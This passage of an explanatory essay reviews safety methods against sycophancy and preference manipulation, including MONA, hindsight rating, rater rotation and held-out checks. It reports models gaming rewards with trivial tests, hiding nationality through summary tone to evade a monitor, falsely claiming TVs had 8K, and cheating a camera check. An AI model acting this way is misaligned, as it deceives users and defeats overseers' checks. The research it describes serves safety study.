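The choice of default preferences also matters. If designers hold preferences at their starting values, the objective closely resembles initial reward and can cause the same lock-in. If they instead use the preferences people would have had under another policy, they need a believable forecast of those preferences. Experiments generally can't supply one beyond a single step, because nobody can observe a reader who has read an article but still has the preferences she would have had without it. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions.

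Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built to study hidden incentives. It slowed the drift in readers' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if people are *stable*, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to harm them.

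The method also made little difference to which readers stayed. The researchers had treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly win readers by serving them well. A company worried about population change would have to treat loyalty as delicate too.

### Short horizons with human approval

Shortening the horizon removes the reward for some slow kinds of influence, but it can also leave a system unable to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this by having a person supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training considers only the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later:

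reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests kept out of training. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they counted rewards when training each step.

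A chatbot trained with MONA would not be rewarded for making a user more lenient next week. But Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single reply, and that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

The approval must also depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. In a second experiment, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide each case from its summary. Ordinary training taught it to signal the nationality covertly through the summary's tone, and MONA prevented this. When approval instead depended on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the covert signals returned.

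MONA's main drawback is that a system won't learn good strategies its overseer can't recognize. The researchers give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems and advise developers to improve their monitoring first.

MONA also needs a good overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a toy world where an agent should push one box into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best of several overseers that had learned from examples, it never cheated, but it mostly failed at the task and behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the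 short training may explain both the failures and the absence of cheating.

### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed evaluation takes nearly the opposite approach by letting raters learn how things turned out before they judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a shopping chatbot. A language model played customers who asked about three products, bought one or none, and rated the advice. The researchers set the true value of each choice at −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 was worth 0.8.

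When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, although neither did. When customers saw a simulated result of their purchase before rating, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K. The version trained on these later ratings also did better in an online study with human participants.

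Simulating the outcome saves months of waiting, but the simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors matter less than they seem to, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by causing them. Farquhar and colleagues are more cautious about hindsight in general, arguing that feedback based on outcomes can reward multi-step strategies that nobody understands, as in their loan experiment, and that feedback based on foresight will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

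Which of them is right probably depends on the task. Hindsight works well when the user's judgement was wrong but her wants have stayed the same. For example, she can find out later whether the television she bought has 8K. Hindsight offers little protection against preference change. Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, would give the feed that changed him an excellent rating.

### Rotating raters

A company can limit how long each rater is exposed to its system. Suppose a rater's approval of flattery rises by one percentage point a week. If raters serve for 26 weeks and start at different times, the average rater has served 13 weeks and shifted by 13 points. Four-week terms would cut the average shift to two points, but the company would have to recruit and train six or seven times as many people. Each new group might also differ from the last, and the company would have to compare the groups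 on anchor items to account for this.

There seems to be no published trial of rotating paid raters. The closest evidence is from context swapping, which moves learning systems between groups of simulated users. In the news-site experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, swapping slowed the drift at first. But it eventually made the recommender more accurate, so the simulated readers saw more of what they already liked and changed more than they would have without swapping. Rotating human raters is different enough that it might not have the same result. But rotation would not prevent a reply from flattering a rater on her first day, and new recruits may already have spent years using similar chatbots at home.

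### Outcome checks that stay out of training

The coding experiment shows why a company needs a measure of success that training never uses. The model that wrote simple tests got a higher reward than the one trained with MONA, and only the separate tests showed that the first model's programs were worse. For the writing chatbot, blind marks for users' essays could be that separate measure.

Such checks can be slow and expensive, and some uses of a chatbot have no obvious outcome to check. A conversation about grief, for example, can't be marked like an essay. A check also loses its independence if the company repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the chatbot. If the company tries twenty versions and releases the one with the best essay marks, the marks have become a target and the company needs a new check.

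Adding the check to the reward is no substitute. In the loan experiment, training penalized any mention of nationality, and the model left it out of its summaries but conveyed it through their tone. The penalty may not have caused this, because the model did the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead. Either way, a perfect score from the monitor was no evidence that the model was ignoring nationality.

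### Keeping user ratings out of the target

A company could also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to find problems without training on the ratings. This would remove the direct reward for pleasing users in ways they might later regret. The evidence that it would help is suggestive at best, because OpenAI did not isolate the effect of user ratings on its sycophantic update.

Excluding user ratings from training loses information. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Paid annotators may not notice that a reply failed to solve a user's actual problem. Excluding ratings is also only a partial safeguard if a company still uses user trials to decide which version to release, as OpenAI did with that update.

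In its May 2025 account, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It did not promise to stop training on ratings. Because the account only lists commitments, it can't show how closely the company follows them in late 2026.

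The changes have drawbacks. Volunteers who want to test new models are unlikely to be typical users. Giving expert testers more say guards against a model that users like because it flatters them, but it lets a small group of employees overrule what users say they like. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced people who have absorbed its published guidelines, and admits that their work involves "an element of judgment and taste". They also spend a lot of time talking to the company's models, so their standards could drift too.
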